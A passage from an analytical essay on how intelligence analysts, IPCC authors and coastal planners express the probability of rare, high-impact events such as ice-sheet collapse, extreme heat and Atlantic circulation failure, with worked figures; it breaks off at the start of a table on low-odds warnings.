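In the 2017 experiments, officials estimated probabilities considerably more accurately than the public, presumably because they knew more about the subjects, but they were not much better at judging how far to trust their own knowledge. The policymakers in Paris held on to their opinions more firmly than the students did. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers did much better than the officials in Friedman's survey, but the volunteers answered different questions and received scores on their forecasts.

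Officials also have trouble giving probabilities that add up to 100%. In Paris, only 18% of them gave four probabilities that did so before the researchers adjusted the answers, and the students did no better. If officials give each possible outcome slightly too high a probability, as they did in Friedman's paired questions, the relative error will be largest for the least likely outcome. For example, adding five percentage points raises a 60% estimate to 65% but makes a 1% estimate six times as large.

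No official in these experiments seems to have been asked to act on a stated probability below 5%. The lowest probability in the hostage story was 35%. Officials in the 2025 survey could answer 1% or 0%, but the survey was not designed around events that rare.

Testing officials' own estimates of rare events would be hard, because chance can hide the difference between good and bad estimates. A forecaster who gives each of 1,000 separate events a 0.3% chance should expect about three to happen. If the true chance is 0.6%, about six should happen, but there could easily be only three, which would make her forecasts look accurate. It would be much easier to test how officials use such numbers. Researchers could offer one group protection against a 0.3% risk and another group the same protection against a 0.6% risk, then compare how many in each group buy it.

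### Why analysts resist numbers

The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone" percentages for likelihood. A 2007 intelligence estimate said that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Kent partly shared this concern. He dropped his first chart, which had eleven terms, because the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions.

The hostage experiment is the best evidence against the fear that numbers make officials keener to act, since it found no such effect. But both versions of the story told officials that the estimates were subjective and that the analysts lacked complete information, so the experiment didn't test numbers without caveats. In government, people can easily drop those caveats when they copy a number from one document to another. When Kent's office had to estimate how a foreign power might divide a nuclear stockpile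 that barely existed, it printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text. An estimate such as "0.3%" may need the same care, because it looks more exact than "65%".

Analysts also fear blame. Kent admitted that analysts often chose phrases such as "serious possibility" because these seemed to say something definite while relieving the writer of responsibility. According to Friedman, the US intelligence community has traditionally resisted collecting data on its accuracy, arguing that this could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

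In the 2017 experiment, people who used percentages gave estimates further from 50%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of blame made them cautious with numbers. But nobody's career depended on the answers. The public experiments on failed forecasts are more reassuring, because forecasters who had used numbers lost the least credibility. An agency that keeps no record of its accuracy will still struggle to defend a 1% forecast after the disaster happens, because it can't show how often its other 1% forecasts came true.

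The fear of being misread is a better reason to avoid words than numbers. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the "fair chance" report on the Bay of Pigs plan, later said he had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good", according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues. Words can also mislead when several agencies report on the same threat. *Which Type of Statistical Uncertainty Helps Evidence-Based Policymaking* (Suzuki, 2022) cites research in which people who read two reports calling an event "likely" concluded that it was very likely, while people who read two reports giving a 60% chance still thought the chance was 60%.

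Numbers make disagreements visible, which may be uncomfortable. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". He couldn't tell from the numbers which analysts were right, but he knew that they disagreed. The officials who received the Yugoslavia estimate in 1951 had no way of knowing that the analysts who wrote it disagreed.

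Kent complained that officials demanded estimates even when analysts had almost no basis for them, and threatened to ask somebody less qualified. In such cases he wanted analysts to write only that the outcome was "possible", without an adjective, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. Friedman and colleagues disagree and argue that any belief about probability, however subjective, can in principle be expressed as a number. Kent's rule is a more honest way to convey ignorance, but "possible" doesn't help an official decide whether a risk is above or below 0.4%. If the analyst gave a range such as "between 0.01% and 1%" and stated clearly that it rests on judgment, the official would know that protection might be worth buying and that better evidence could settle the question.

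## How IPCC reports have worded low-likelihood outcomes

IPCC authors face the same problem as Kent's analysts. Governments want to know how likely an ice-sheet collapse is, but the evidence often can't support a number. The IPCC has three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and ways of cutting emissions. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, each group could choose how to express uncertainty in the Fourth Assessment in 2007. An independent review recommended a common approach in 2010, and the guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues followed later that year. IPCC authors used that note for both the Fifth and Sixth Assessments.

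### Choosing between likelihood and confidence

Authors start by rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they state a level of confidence or a probability. If only one of the two is strong, they do the same where they can. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings. What they write also depends on how much they know about the outcome itself:

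| What the authors know | What the guidance tells them to write |
|---|---|
| The outcome is poorly understood or hard to measure | Ratings of evidence and agreement, without a confidence level, and the factors that govern the outcome |
| The direction of a change but not its size | A confidence level, if possible |
| The order of magnitude | A confidence level, if possible, and any assumptions behind the estimate |
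| A range | A probability for the range, if possible, and otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood term or a number, and perhaps the probabilities of other outcomes, including extreme ones |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, with numbers for the tails as far as possible |

A finding about ice-sheet collapse might move down this table over several assessments. Researchers may at first understand the ice too poorly to state any confidence, then agree that warming makes a collapse more likely, and only much later estimate a probability. An official deciding how high to build a sea wall may need a number long before then. The guidance lets authors base a probability on expert judgment, including formal surveys of experts, so they don't have to wait for a well-tested model.

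The rules are less clear about probabilities that rest on weaker evidence. In one paragraph, Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors who give the likelihood of an event should have high or very high confidence in it. In another, they say authors needn't state their confidence if it is high, which implies that authors may give a likelihood with lower confidence if they state it. *Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that the framework was applied inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment, and notes that the IPCC had not updated it since 2010.

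### Outcomes that fit neither scale

According to *Uncertainty*, the IPCC left rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets out of its 2007 assessment, although it noted the omission. Anyone who read only the sea-level projections would have missed what might be the worst outcome for a coastal city. The chapter points out that levees built for the middle of the projected range are very different from those built for the top.

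The 2010 guidance is meant to prevent such omissions. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on the tails of distributions, using numbers when possible and words otherwise. They also let authors who explain their reasons publish findings with low or very low confidence in "areas of major concern", which would surely include an ice-sheet collapse.

Even so, *Uncertainty* argues that the framework sidelines some knowledge. Authors attach standard terms to their "key findings", so they tend not to treat a result as key if no such term fits it. The chapter mostly discusses social science and Indigenous knowledge, but the same tendency could affect physical outcomes that nobody can quantify.

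Governments add to this pressure when they approve the summaries sentence by sentence. In 2021, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected that "dominant" was not a term from the IPCC's scales, and they regularly asked to delete text that nobody could quantify or clarify. *Uncertainty* suggests that authors may use more standard terms partly because they expect such challenges. But Germany's delegates argued that statements of fact needed no such terms. Unquantified outcomes are easy to challenge in these negotiations, although the sentence on low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes stayed in the summary.

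### How often the reports call something unlikely

According to Teigen, "likely" appears 10 to 20 times as often as "unlikely" in the Fifth Assessment. Juanchich and colleagues put the ratio at 26 to 1 for the Sixth. The counting methods may have differed, so the two figures are weak evidence of an increase, but both show a strong preference for describing what will probably happen.

Much of this preference probably comes from the habit of reporting a "likely" range. Writing that warming will likely be between two values implies something about the chance of warming above the higher one, but doesn't state it. The guidance warns that people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, and suggests that authors consider stating both, but judging by the counts, they usually state only one.

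The 26-to-1 ratio exaggerates the imbalance. The 2021 physical-science report also introduced "low likelihood", which it used slightly more often than "unlikely" (115 times against 99). If the ratio covers the same text, counting both phrases lowers it to about 12 to 1. A "likely" statement also need not be reassuring, since many of the outcomes rated likely are harmful.

### Socolow's complaint about "cannot be excluded"

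The IPCC's 2007 report said that climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) was "likely" to be between 2°C and 4.5°C. It said only that values above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded". The physicist Robert Socolow wanted to tell American readers how probable such a strong climate response was, and he argued in a 2011 essay that this phrase sounded like a lawyer's warning about a risk that nobody takes seriously.

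He had expected a figure of 17%, or about one in six. If the range has a 66% chance of containing the true value, 34% is left over, and half of that lies above 4.5°C. Martin Manning, who had helped lead the physical-science group, reported that the authors had discussed an unpublished chart that included both "17%" and "cannot be excluded". Some of them thought values above 4.5°C were "very unlikely", while others thought nobody could determine the probability.

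Socolow's arithmetic needs some care, because "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and the two tails don't have to be equal. The published range was therefore compatible with any chance from zero to 34% of a value above 4.5°C. This strengthens his complaint, since "cannot be excluded" barely narrowed that span.

Socolow also examined eleven estimates of climate sensitivity that another researcher had compiled. Four of them gave a 22–28% chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C, five gave 3–9%, one gave 14% and one gave 48%. The average is between 15% and 20%, close to Socolow's 17%, but only one estimate is near it. A single consensus figure would have hidden the split between the estimates of 3–9% and those of 22–28%.

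Socolow wanted IPCC authors to report their disagreements about probabilities, for example by writing that some of them thought the probability was 17% and others 5%, and explaining why. An official who would act at 10% could then see that her decision depended on which group was right. He also asked for vivid descriptions of the worst outcomes, such as five metres of sea level rise by 2100, and for explicit guidance on when authors may stay silent. He argued that, without outside pressure, groups of experts usually say nothing about improbable outcomes they don't understand well.

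### Sutton's complaint about "very unlikely"

The 2013 IPCC report called a climate sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely", with medium confidence. Sutton (2018), who had been a lead author of that report, objected in *ESD Ideas* that terms such as "very unlikely" are "a clear steer that policymakers should largely ignore such possibilities".

His argument starts from a common definition of risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. The 2013 report called a climate sensitivity below 1°C "extremely unlikely" and one above 6°C "very unlikely". Almost all the harm is at the upper end, but the similar labels make the two tails look about equally unimportant. If damage doubles with each extra degree, a sensitivity of 6°C is 32 times as harmful as one of 1°C. At the highest probabilities the labels allow, 10% for the upper outcome and 5% for the lower, the upper outcome contributes 64 times as much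 to the expected damage.

Sutton proposed that authors choose a few important quantities and describe a physically plausible high-impact scenario for each. They would separately state the scenario's likelihood and its impact if it happened, with a confidence level for each. For example, he rated a partial collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet this century "unlikely" (medium confidence) and wrote that, if it happened, it could add up to several tenths of a metre to sea-level rise (medium confidence). The 2010 guidance had already suggested rating causes and effects separately, but Sutton found that the 2013 summary contained hardly anything about abrupt changes and little or nothing about their impacts.

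The 2021 summary came closer to Sutton's proposal, since its passage on the Atlantic circulation included the kind of conditional statement he had asked for. But it gave only a confidence level for a collapse of the circulation, whereas Sutton, in an example based on the Fifth Assessment, had called a collapse this century "very unlikely" (a chance of at most 10%). An official who compared the two reports couldn't tell whether scientists now thought a collapse was more probable or were just less willing to quantify it.

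Sutton's own method wouldn't show a rising probability either, although it does give policymakers a reason to care about improbable outcomes. He wanted authors to use scenarios in the 0–10% range and thought that attempts to be more precise were unlikely to succeed. If the chance of a collapse rose from 0.5% to 8%, a statement written his way would stay the same.

### The case for standard terms and caution

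A common vocabulary lets readers compare findings from hundreds of authors. When each working group had its own approach, readers couldn't assume that similar words meant similar things. The guidance also requires a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding, so readers can check why its authors chose "unlikely". According to *Uncertainty*, these accounts also help authors defend their wording when governments challenge it. A freely chosen phrase such as "a worrying possibility" would be much harder to defend.

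Juanchich and colleagues found in experiments that "unlikely" directs attention away from an outcome. They accept that this is sometimes the right effect, as in "it is unlikely that the current climate change is natural", where readers should put aside the idea of a natural cause. The case against "unlikely" is therefore strongest for outcomes that deserve preparation, and authors could keep using the likelihood scale for other findings.

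There are also good reasons to be cautious about numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from gaps in their understanding. A precise probability for an ice-sheet collapse could easily reflect both errors, but so could a narrow "likely" range. They also suggest that report authors write down their own estimates before a group discussion, which would produce the record of disagreement that Socolow wanted.

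They also warn that authors' estimates can stay closer to previously published values than the evidence justifies. When this happens with a rising probability, successive reports will raise it in several small steps when the evidence called for one large one. Readers would then be right to expect a further rise after each report, and the authors would be at fault.

Some scientists also worry that describing catastrophes will look like scaremongering. Sutton thought this worry partly explained why earlier reports concentrated on the likely range, but he called it misguided because policymakers need to know about high-impact scenarios. He seems right about ministers who have to plan for such scenarios. The worry is more reasonable when a newspaper reports the scenario without its probability, so authors have good reason to put both in the same sentence.

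### A label for two kinds of outcome

The Sixth Assessment's term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" covers outcomes whose probability is low or poorly known. According to its glossary, authors consider such outcomes because they may be "material risks" even though they aren't necessarily the most likely ones. The definition sets no threshold for a low probability.

In November 2025, 65 scientists met in Paris to discuss this and other definitions before work began on the Seventh Assessment. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, organised the workshop with the IPCC. WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026) records the discussions. It carries a disclaimer that its contents "DO NOT reflect the official policy or the views of IPCC", and the IPCC has not reviewed them. The contents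 may still influence the Seventh Assessment, since 40 of the participants had direct links to it.

The participants agreed that "low likelihood" wrongly implies that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it low. One group said that the probability is unknown in most cases. They proposed the term "High Impact Potential" for events whose probability is not well known but whose impacts would be severe on a large scale. After debating "possible" and "plausible", they settled on "potential" because they wanted a word that didn't imply a probability.

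The new label, "High Impact Potential", has another advantage that the participants don't mention. It would still fit if the outcome became more likely. With the old label, if warming raised the chance of an ice-sheet collapse from 1% to 30%, authors would have to decide when to stop calling it a low-likelihood outcome, and until they did, the name would contradict the warning.

But the proposed definition covers only events whose probability is not well known, so an outcome with a well-supported chance of 1 in 1,000 would no longer have a name. Officials also couldn't judge from the word "potential" how worried to be, because it could describe a chance of 0.01% or 40%. They would still need at least a rough probability range to compare with the cost of protection.

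### Advice on what to tell non-specialists

Sue Escott, a media professional, ran sessions at the workshop on how to explain these events. She told the scientists that people take "a very small chance" to mean that something might happen and "low likelihood" to mean that it probably won't. This agrees with the experiments on directionality. The new label uses neither phrase, so authors must still choose between them when they describe a particular event's probability.

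Escott also said that deep uncertainty is "impossibly challenging for policymakers" and can lead to paralysis. If she is right, officials could find it harder to act if reports replaced "low likelihood" with a statement that nobody knows the probability. She suggested linking the unknowns to actions people can take and saying when scientists expect to know more. An author might write that the chance of an ice sheet collapsing is uncertain, that a higher sea wall would help in any case, and that new measurements should narrow the estimate within ten years.

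The notes from her sessions recommend starting with something the audience already knows, moving quickly to the consequences and avoiding "doomsday scenarios". Scientists could explain an event by saying what they know, what is less certain and what they are doing about it. The notes also advise correcting misunderstandings about timescales, since "abrupt" can suggest hours or days when the change may take decades. These suggestions came from a consultant and small groups of scientists, and WCRP and IPCC do not report testing them on policymakers.

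The notes list "How likely are they to happen?" among "the big unanswered questions". A minister choosing between a sea wall and a hospital will still ask how likely a collapse is, even if scientists describe its consequences as vividly as Socolow wanted.

### Plans for the Seventh Assessment

The physical-science volume of the Seventh Assessment will include the first IPCC chapter devoted to these events. Several governments had asked for a special report on tipping points. The chapter's agreed title mentions abrupt changes, tipping points and "low-likelihood high impact events", the term that the workshop wanted to replace. The workshop's organisers gave the proposed definitions to the assessment's authors at their first meeting in December 2025, and the authors are free to reject them.

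None of the workshop's 84 recommendations would change the 2010 likelihood scale, but several concern uncertainty. One asks authors to agree on a way to assess and communicate uncertainty that builds up along a chain of events, as when melting ice in Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, which then disrupts the monsoon. If each of the three steps had a 50% chance given the one before, the whole chain would have a 12.5% chance. An author who called each step "about as likely as not" would leave readers to work this out.

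Another recommendation is for researchers to determine how much each fraction of a degree of avoided warming reduces the probability of triggering such events. This would supply the starting probability and the size of the increase, both missing from the IPCC's 2021 statement on rising probabilities. IPCC authors could then write, for example, that another half degree raises the chance of a particular collapse by 2100 from about 1% to between 2% and 5%, and officials could compare that increase with what it would cost them to prevent it.

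## How climate reports show a probability rising with warming

The 2021 summary by Allan and colleagues gives figures for the rising probability of heatwaves, which occur often enough in climate models to be counted. It gives none for the rising probability of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. For ice sheets and ocean currents, IPCC reports have relied on coloured charts, written scenarios and a dashed line on a graph.

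### Heatwaves at each level of warming

One chart in the summary starts from the daily temperature that land areas exceeded once in 50 years, on average, between 1850 and 1900. It then shows how many years out of 50 would exceed the same temperature at four levels of global warming. Dividing by 50 gives the chance in any one year:

| Global warming | Years out of 50 (range) | Chance in any year | Extra heat in a once-in-50-years event |
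|---|---|---|---|
| None (1850–1900) | 1 | 2% | none |
| 1°C | 4.8 (2.3–6.4) | 10% | 1.2°C |
| 1.5°C | 8.6 (4.3–10.7) | 17% | 2.0°C |
| 2°C | 13.9 (6.9–16.6) | 28% | 2.7°C |
| 4°C | 39.2 (27.0–41.4) | 78% | 5.3°C |

The chart prints the second column as a multiplier, so the entry for the extreme at 2°C is "13.9 times". That number compares a future climate with one that no living official has experienced. The event is only 2.9 times as likely at 2°C as at 1°C, and this ratio is probably more useful to somebody planning hospitals.

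Ratios can also hide an acceleration. The yearly chance rises by 7.6 percentage points between 1°C and 1.5°C of warming, and by 10.6 points between 1.5°C and 2°C. As ratios, those increases are 1.8 and 1.6, which make the rise seem to be slowing down.

The multipliers also have a ceiling, because an event that used to happen in one year out of 50 can't happen in more than all 50. At 4°C of warming, the multiplier for heat that used to come once in ten years is 9.4, far below the 39.2 for once-in-50-years heat. But a multiplier of 9.4 raises the yearly chance from 10% to 94%, which is almost certain. Allan and colleagues also state, with high confidence, that percentage changes in frequency are larger for rarer events. This agrees with the bell-curve arithmetic, although the chart doesn't cover events rarer than once in 50 years, such as a once-in-1,000-years heatwave.

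Claims Journal (2021) reported that heatwaves which once struck every 50 years now come once a decade. That is a fair translation of 4.8 years out of 50 and is easy to understand, but it omits the chart's range, under which the true interval could be anywhere from 8 to 22 years.

The range is easy to misread. Allan and colleagues took the middle 90% of the model results and labelled it "likely", which on the IPCC's scale means only a chance of at least 66%. A similar step in the 2013 report confused coastal planners, as described below.

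The chart also averages over all the land on Earth. Regional results are in a separate chart in the full report, IPCC's *Projected changes in the frequency of extreme temperature events*, which also adds a 3°C level. Both charts use warming levels instead of dates, so the numbers stay valid whatever happens to emissions, but an official planning for 2045 also needs an estimate of how warm that year will be.

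### The chance of 6°C

Weitzman and the economist Gernot Wagner made a similar table showing how the chance of a much worse outcome, eventual warming of 6°C or more, changes with the concentration of greenhouse gases. *New Climate-Economic Thinking* puts that chance at more than 10% if concentrations end up around 700 parts per million, a level taken from an International Energy Agency scenario. Wagner and Weitzman stressed that average warming rises steadily with the concentration, while the chance of extreme warming rises sharply.

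Eventual warming is approximately the climate sensitivity multiplied by log₂(C/280), where C is the concentration in parts per million and 280 is its level before industrialisation. At 700 parts per million the multiplier is 1.32, so warming exceeds 6°C if the sensitivity is above about 4.5°C.

Wagner and Zeckhauser's *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* reports that the "likely" range for climate sensitivity was 1.5–4.5°C for most of four decades. The middle columns below show the results if this range has a 78% chance of containing the true value (halfway between the IPCC's minimums for "likely" and "very likely") and the logarithm of sensitivity follows a bell curve. The last column uses the 2021 assessment's "very likely" range of 2–5°C, as given in the IPCC's *Illustrating concepts of low-likelihood outcomes*, and treats "very likely" as exactly 90%.

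| Concentration (parts per million) | Median warming, older range | Chance of more than 6°C, older range | Chance of more than 6°C, 2021 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1.8°C | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 550 | 2.5°C | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 700 | 3.4°C | 11% | 10% |

With the older range, the median roughly doubles between the first row and the last, while the chance of 6°C rises more than thirtyfold.

The table also separates the two reasons for a change in the estimate. Estimates change down each column because the concentration rises, and from the third column to the fourth because the evidence was revised. At 550 parts per million, the newer evidence cuts the chance by more than two-thirds. At 700 it makes little difference, because the 2021 assessment ruled out low sensitivities as well as high ones, which raised the median.

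These figures are much less solid than the heatwave figures. Reading "likely" as exactly 66% raises the older estimate at 700 parts per million from 11% to 17%. The shape of the curve is also a choice. In PBS's *The Odds of Disaster*, Weitzman acknowledged that each scientist has a favourite formula, and said he used the IPCC's as the consensus. A hostile review, the Cato Institute's *Climate Shock*, criticises the 11% figure for resting on "fairly sketchy probability estimates" by other researchers. The reviewer is right that "11%" looks too exact. "Somewhere around 10%, and far less if concentrations stay below 550" would withstand the criticism and still matter to a government.

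Later evidence has mostly lowered the estimate. Wagner wrote in HeraldNet's *Carbon's impact on temperature worse than we thought* that the most extreme outcomes had become less likely, though he still saw "a small chance, but a chance nonetheless". The forum post *Good news on climate change* argues that the risk of more than 6°C now looks much lower than it did in 2015. Its two authors agree on the direction and relative size of this change but disagree "a fair amount" about the absolute risk. It matters how much of such a change comes from lower expected emissions and how much from better knowledge of the climate, because governments can reverse progress on emissions.

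Wagner and Weitzman's 10% is also for "eventual" warming, which takes decades to centuries. A reader could easily mistake it for the chance of 6°C by 2100, which would be much smaller.

### Burning embers

Many harms from warming have no agreed unit of measurement, so IPCC authors have used colour to summarise them. "Burning embers" are vertical bars plotted against global temperature, with hotter colours for higher risk. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), they first appeared in the 2001 assessment, with one bar for each of five "reasons for concern". One of these is "large-scale singular events", such as the loss of an ice sheet.

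Groups of authors set the colours by reading the published studies and judging at which temperatures the risk passes from one level to the next. The colour changes gradually between levels because the evidence rarely supports a sharp line. A minister can see in a few seconds that the danger grows with each fraction of a degree and roughly where it becomes serious.

The IPCC's "burning embers" charts use colour to show how risk rises with temperature, but they don't show probability separately. Risk in these charts combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so the same red could stand for widespread crop losses that are almost certain or for a 2% chance of losing an ice sheet, which call for different policies. The charts also leave out dates, although the IPCC has drawn a version that shows the colours year by year from 2020 to 2090. That version has separate bars for different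 emissions scenarios and for low, middle and high climate sensitivity, which makes it more useful for planning but harder to read.

Ember diagrams make it easy to tell a growing risk from a revised one. The colours along a single bar show how risk rises with warming, and a change in the colour at 2°C from one report to the next shows that experts have revised their assessment. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues (2020) compared successive reports and found that the assessed risk at a given temperature had generally risen with each one, which they attribute to accumulating evidence.

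These repeated upward revisions give readers some reason to expect the next report's colours to show higher risk, and to treat the current ones as understating it. The inference isn't conclusive, because the choice of risks and the methods also changed between reports.

Zommers and colleagues want a more explicit procedure for collecting the experts' judgments. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *IPCC review reveals climate impacts occur at lower temperatures than previously thought* summarises their recommendations. A moderator from outside the IPCC would gather and anonymise the judgments, and the organisers would publish the protocol in advance. Anonymity should make the experts less likely to converge on one view. Their separate judgments would also show how far they disagreed, which a colour gradient can't do.

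### Storylines and "cannot be ruled out"

A storyline describes how an outcome could come about without giving its probability. In 2000, IPCC authors used storylines for future emissions, combining a narrative about society with numbers from models. They refused some scientists' requests to say which future was most likely, arguing that any probability would mislead because emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. The IPCC's 2021 assessment used storylines for physical events. In its storyline for sea level, floating ice shelves break up early, Antarctic ice becomes unstable over a wide area, and Greenland loses ice faster than expected.

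The refusal to give a probability is harder to justify for ice than for emissions, since ice doesn't make choices. IPCC authors did once give probabilities for it. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, collected the wording from each report:

| Report | Large loss of Antarctic ice within about a century |
|---|---|
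| 1990 | Rapid disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet is "unlikely" |
| 1995 | The likelihood of a major rise in sea level from its collapse by 2100 is "low" |
| 2001 | Major loss of its grounded ice is "very unlikely" |
| 2007 | Authors "cannot assess the likelihood" of faster ice discharge |
| 2013 | Collapse of some sectors could add up to several tenths of a metre (medium confidence) |
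| 2019 | Instabilities could push the rise above the likely range (low confidence) |
| 2021 | A "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" adds more than a metre under high emissions |

Between 1990 and 2001 the planet warmed, but the reports' wording became, if anything, more reassuring. Then scientists were surprised by observations that their ice-sheet models couldn't explain, and the reports stopped giving a probability. The changes in the table therefore mostly reflect scientists learning how little they knew. The danger may have grown with warming over those three decades, but nobody can measure that growth from the reports' wording. The glaciologist John Mercer had said in 1978 that there was no way of knowing whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

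The current summary, by Allan and colleagues, gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63–1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, measured from 1995–2014. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes" (low confidence). This improves on the bare "cannot be excluded" that annoyed Socolow in the 2007 report by including amounts, dates and a reason. But "cannot be ruled out" still doesn't give a probability, and the same summary also uses it for a series of huge volcanic eruptions, which are unrelated to warming.

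On the graph, shaded bands show likely ranges and a separate dashed curve shows the possible effect of the poorly understood ice processes. The graph measures from 1900, so its figures are about 16 centimetres higher than those in the text.

Kopp and colleagues explain how the IPCC produced the projections behind the curve. It used four probability distributions for sea level in 2100. Two relied on groups of ice-sheet models, one on a single Antarctic model that lets tall ice cliffs fail, and one on a structured survey of experts. The IPCC drew a band around the distributions, called a probability box or p-box, rather than averaging them. The band widens where the distributions disagree. The IPCC assigned medium confidence to the band around the first two, which supplied the likely range, and low confidence to the wider band around all four.

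The dashed curve follows the 83rd percentile of projections that include the poorly understood processes. If that is the upper edge of the wider band, as it seems to be, even the most pessimistic of the four distributions gives only about a 17% chance that the sea will rise above the curve. An official who would act only if that chance exceeded 20% therefore doesn't need to know which distribution is right, but one who would act at 5% does, and can ask the scientists about it. The IPCC did not label the curve with a likelihood, but New Jersey's advisers did something close to this in 2019, when they marked the upper values in their own table as having a "<17% chance" of being exceeded.

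The curve covers only very high emissions. The report also includes low-confidence projections for low emissions, where the unstable ice adds relatively little, but there was too little research to make projections for the levels in between, which is where current policies point. The projections therefore show that the danger is small at low emissions and large at very high emissions, but not how it grows across the range that governments are deciding about.

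### What coastal planners did with the numbers

Planners rarely use an IPCC projection directly. A regional panel adapts it, a government agency turns the panel's report into guidance, and an engineer picks a number from the guidance. Some of the meaning can disappear at each step.

Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used the 2013 sea-level figures and were written without IPCC authors. Four gave the "likely" range a 90% chance of containing the true rise, and one gave it a chance of at least 66%. The sea-level chapter's intended figure was about 66%, which none of the five used. The error matters most for the worst outcomes. If the two tails are equal, a 66% range leaves a 17% chance of a rise above its top and a 90% range leaves 5%, so a planner who assumed 90% would have understated that chance more than threefold.

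The planners had an excuse, because the summary explained the 2013 range in a footnote to a table. The range came from the middle 90% of model results, but the IPCC downgraded it to "likely" to allow for errors the models share. Planners handled the IPCC's warning about Antarctic collapse only slightly better. Four of the five assessments considered extra sea level rise from Antarctica, but only one gave that warning as its reason.

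In 2017, California's advisers published the median, the likely range and the 95th and 99.5th percentiles of projected sea-level rise. They also included an extreme scenario, called H++, without assigning it a probability. The state's guidance recommended that planners choose among these projections according to how much risk they could accept. It recommended the top of the likely range (the 83rd percentile) for projects with low risk aversion, and H++ for those with extremely high risk aversion.

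This lets a planner decide without a probability for the worst case, but the estimate of the worst case can also change. California's scenario drew on a federal estimate that sea level could plausibly rise by at most 2.5 metres by 2100. After the IPCC's 2021 assessment, federal scientists cut the top of their range to 2 metres, although the ice had not become any safer. Anyone who had designed for 2.5 metres had paid for half a metre of protection that the new scenarios didn't call for.

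In an early draft, Maryland's panel put both its more certain and less certain projections in tables. The panel worried that readers would give them equal weight, so it moved the less certain set into the text below. The risk now is that people will copy the table without the text. The IPCC's dashed curve is a compromise, since it is in the graph but looks different from everything else there. Kopp and colleagues expect this to make policymakers' work easier. Several of them helped write the 2021 summary, so it would be good for somebody else to test how planners read the curve.

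### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic circulation shows how hard it can be to tell whether a probability has gone up. As described earlier, Sutton called a collapse this century "very unlikely", based on the 2013 assessment, whereas the 2021 assessment stated with medium confidence that there would be none before 2100. The 2021 summary also called the circulation "very likely" to weaken this century in every emissions scenario, and a hurried reader may well take that "very likely" to mean collapse.

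*Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025), which has 160 authors, lists among its key messages that the circulation is "at risk of collapse below 2°C". It also says that every fraction of a degree adds to the risk of triggering a collapse. After the two IPCC statements, this sounds like a sharp increase in the danger, from "very unlikely" to "at risk" in a little over a decade.

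The statements aren't directly comparable, though, because the two from the IPCC's assessments concern a collapse by a certain date, while the 2025 message concerns a level of warming and gives no date. It also seems to be about the point at which a collapse becomes unavoidable, which could come long before the collapse itself. A scientist could consistently believe that the circulation will probably last until 2100 and that 1.8°C of warming might make its eventual collapse unavoidable. "At risk" also isn't a term on any likelihood scale, so it could mean 3% or 40%.

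The danger has presumably grown somewhat. Allan and colleagues put warming at 1.09°C for the decade to 2020, and Lenton and colleagues put it at 1.4°C in 2025. If warming makes a collapse of the circulation more likely, as both groups hold, the world is now closer to one. Scientists may also have learned more about the circulation in those years.

An adviser can separate the effect of warming from the effect of new evidence if she has estimates at fixed levels of warming. Suppose scientists once estimated a 2% chance of eventually losing the circulation in a world held at 1.1°C, and a 3% chance at 1.4°C. The world then warms from 1.1°C to 1.4°C, and new research doubles both estimates, to 4% and 6%. The published chance for the present climate rises from 2% to 6%. Warming multiplied it by 1.5 and new evidence multiplied it by 2. The adviser can show this by reporting 2%, 3% and 6% in order,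 with 3% labelled as the old estimate for today's temperature. This method doesn't work for a forecast for a fixed date such as 2100, because that forecast should already include the expected warming.

A sceptical official could also point out that the 2025 report tells leaders at the COP30 climate summit to act immediately, which was a reason to choose an alarming phrase. Governments approve the IPCC's wording line by line, which encourages less alarming language. Until somebody publishes a number, the official would be wrong to conclude from "at risk" that the odds have risen tenfold, or from "medium confidence" that they are negligible.

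A policymaker can still ask for information that doesn't depend on the odds. An inland farmer in western Europe has little to fear from Antarctic ice loss but much to fear from a failing Atlantic circulation, which could make his region colder and drier. A coastal planner has to worry about both because both raise sea levels. Each needs a storyline written for his own decisions. Both would also benefit from continuous ocean measurements, which might show a collapse becoming more likely even if nobody can say how likely it is now. Lenton and colleagues argue that waiting for certainty would mean acting too late. Waiting for a warning would also be too late if preparations take longer than the notice it gives, and a government can find out for itself how long its preparations would take.

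## Warnings issued at low odds for earthquakes, an asteroid and a flu strain

Scientists and governments can argue for years about how to describe an ice-sheet collapse, but when tremors shake a city or a new flu strain appears, officials may have only hours or days to decide what to say about a disaster that will probably not happen. The table shows what officials said in five such cases.

| Warning | Usual chance | Chance at the time | What officials said | What happened |
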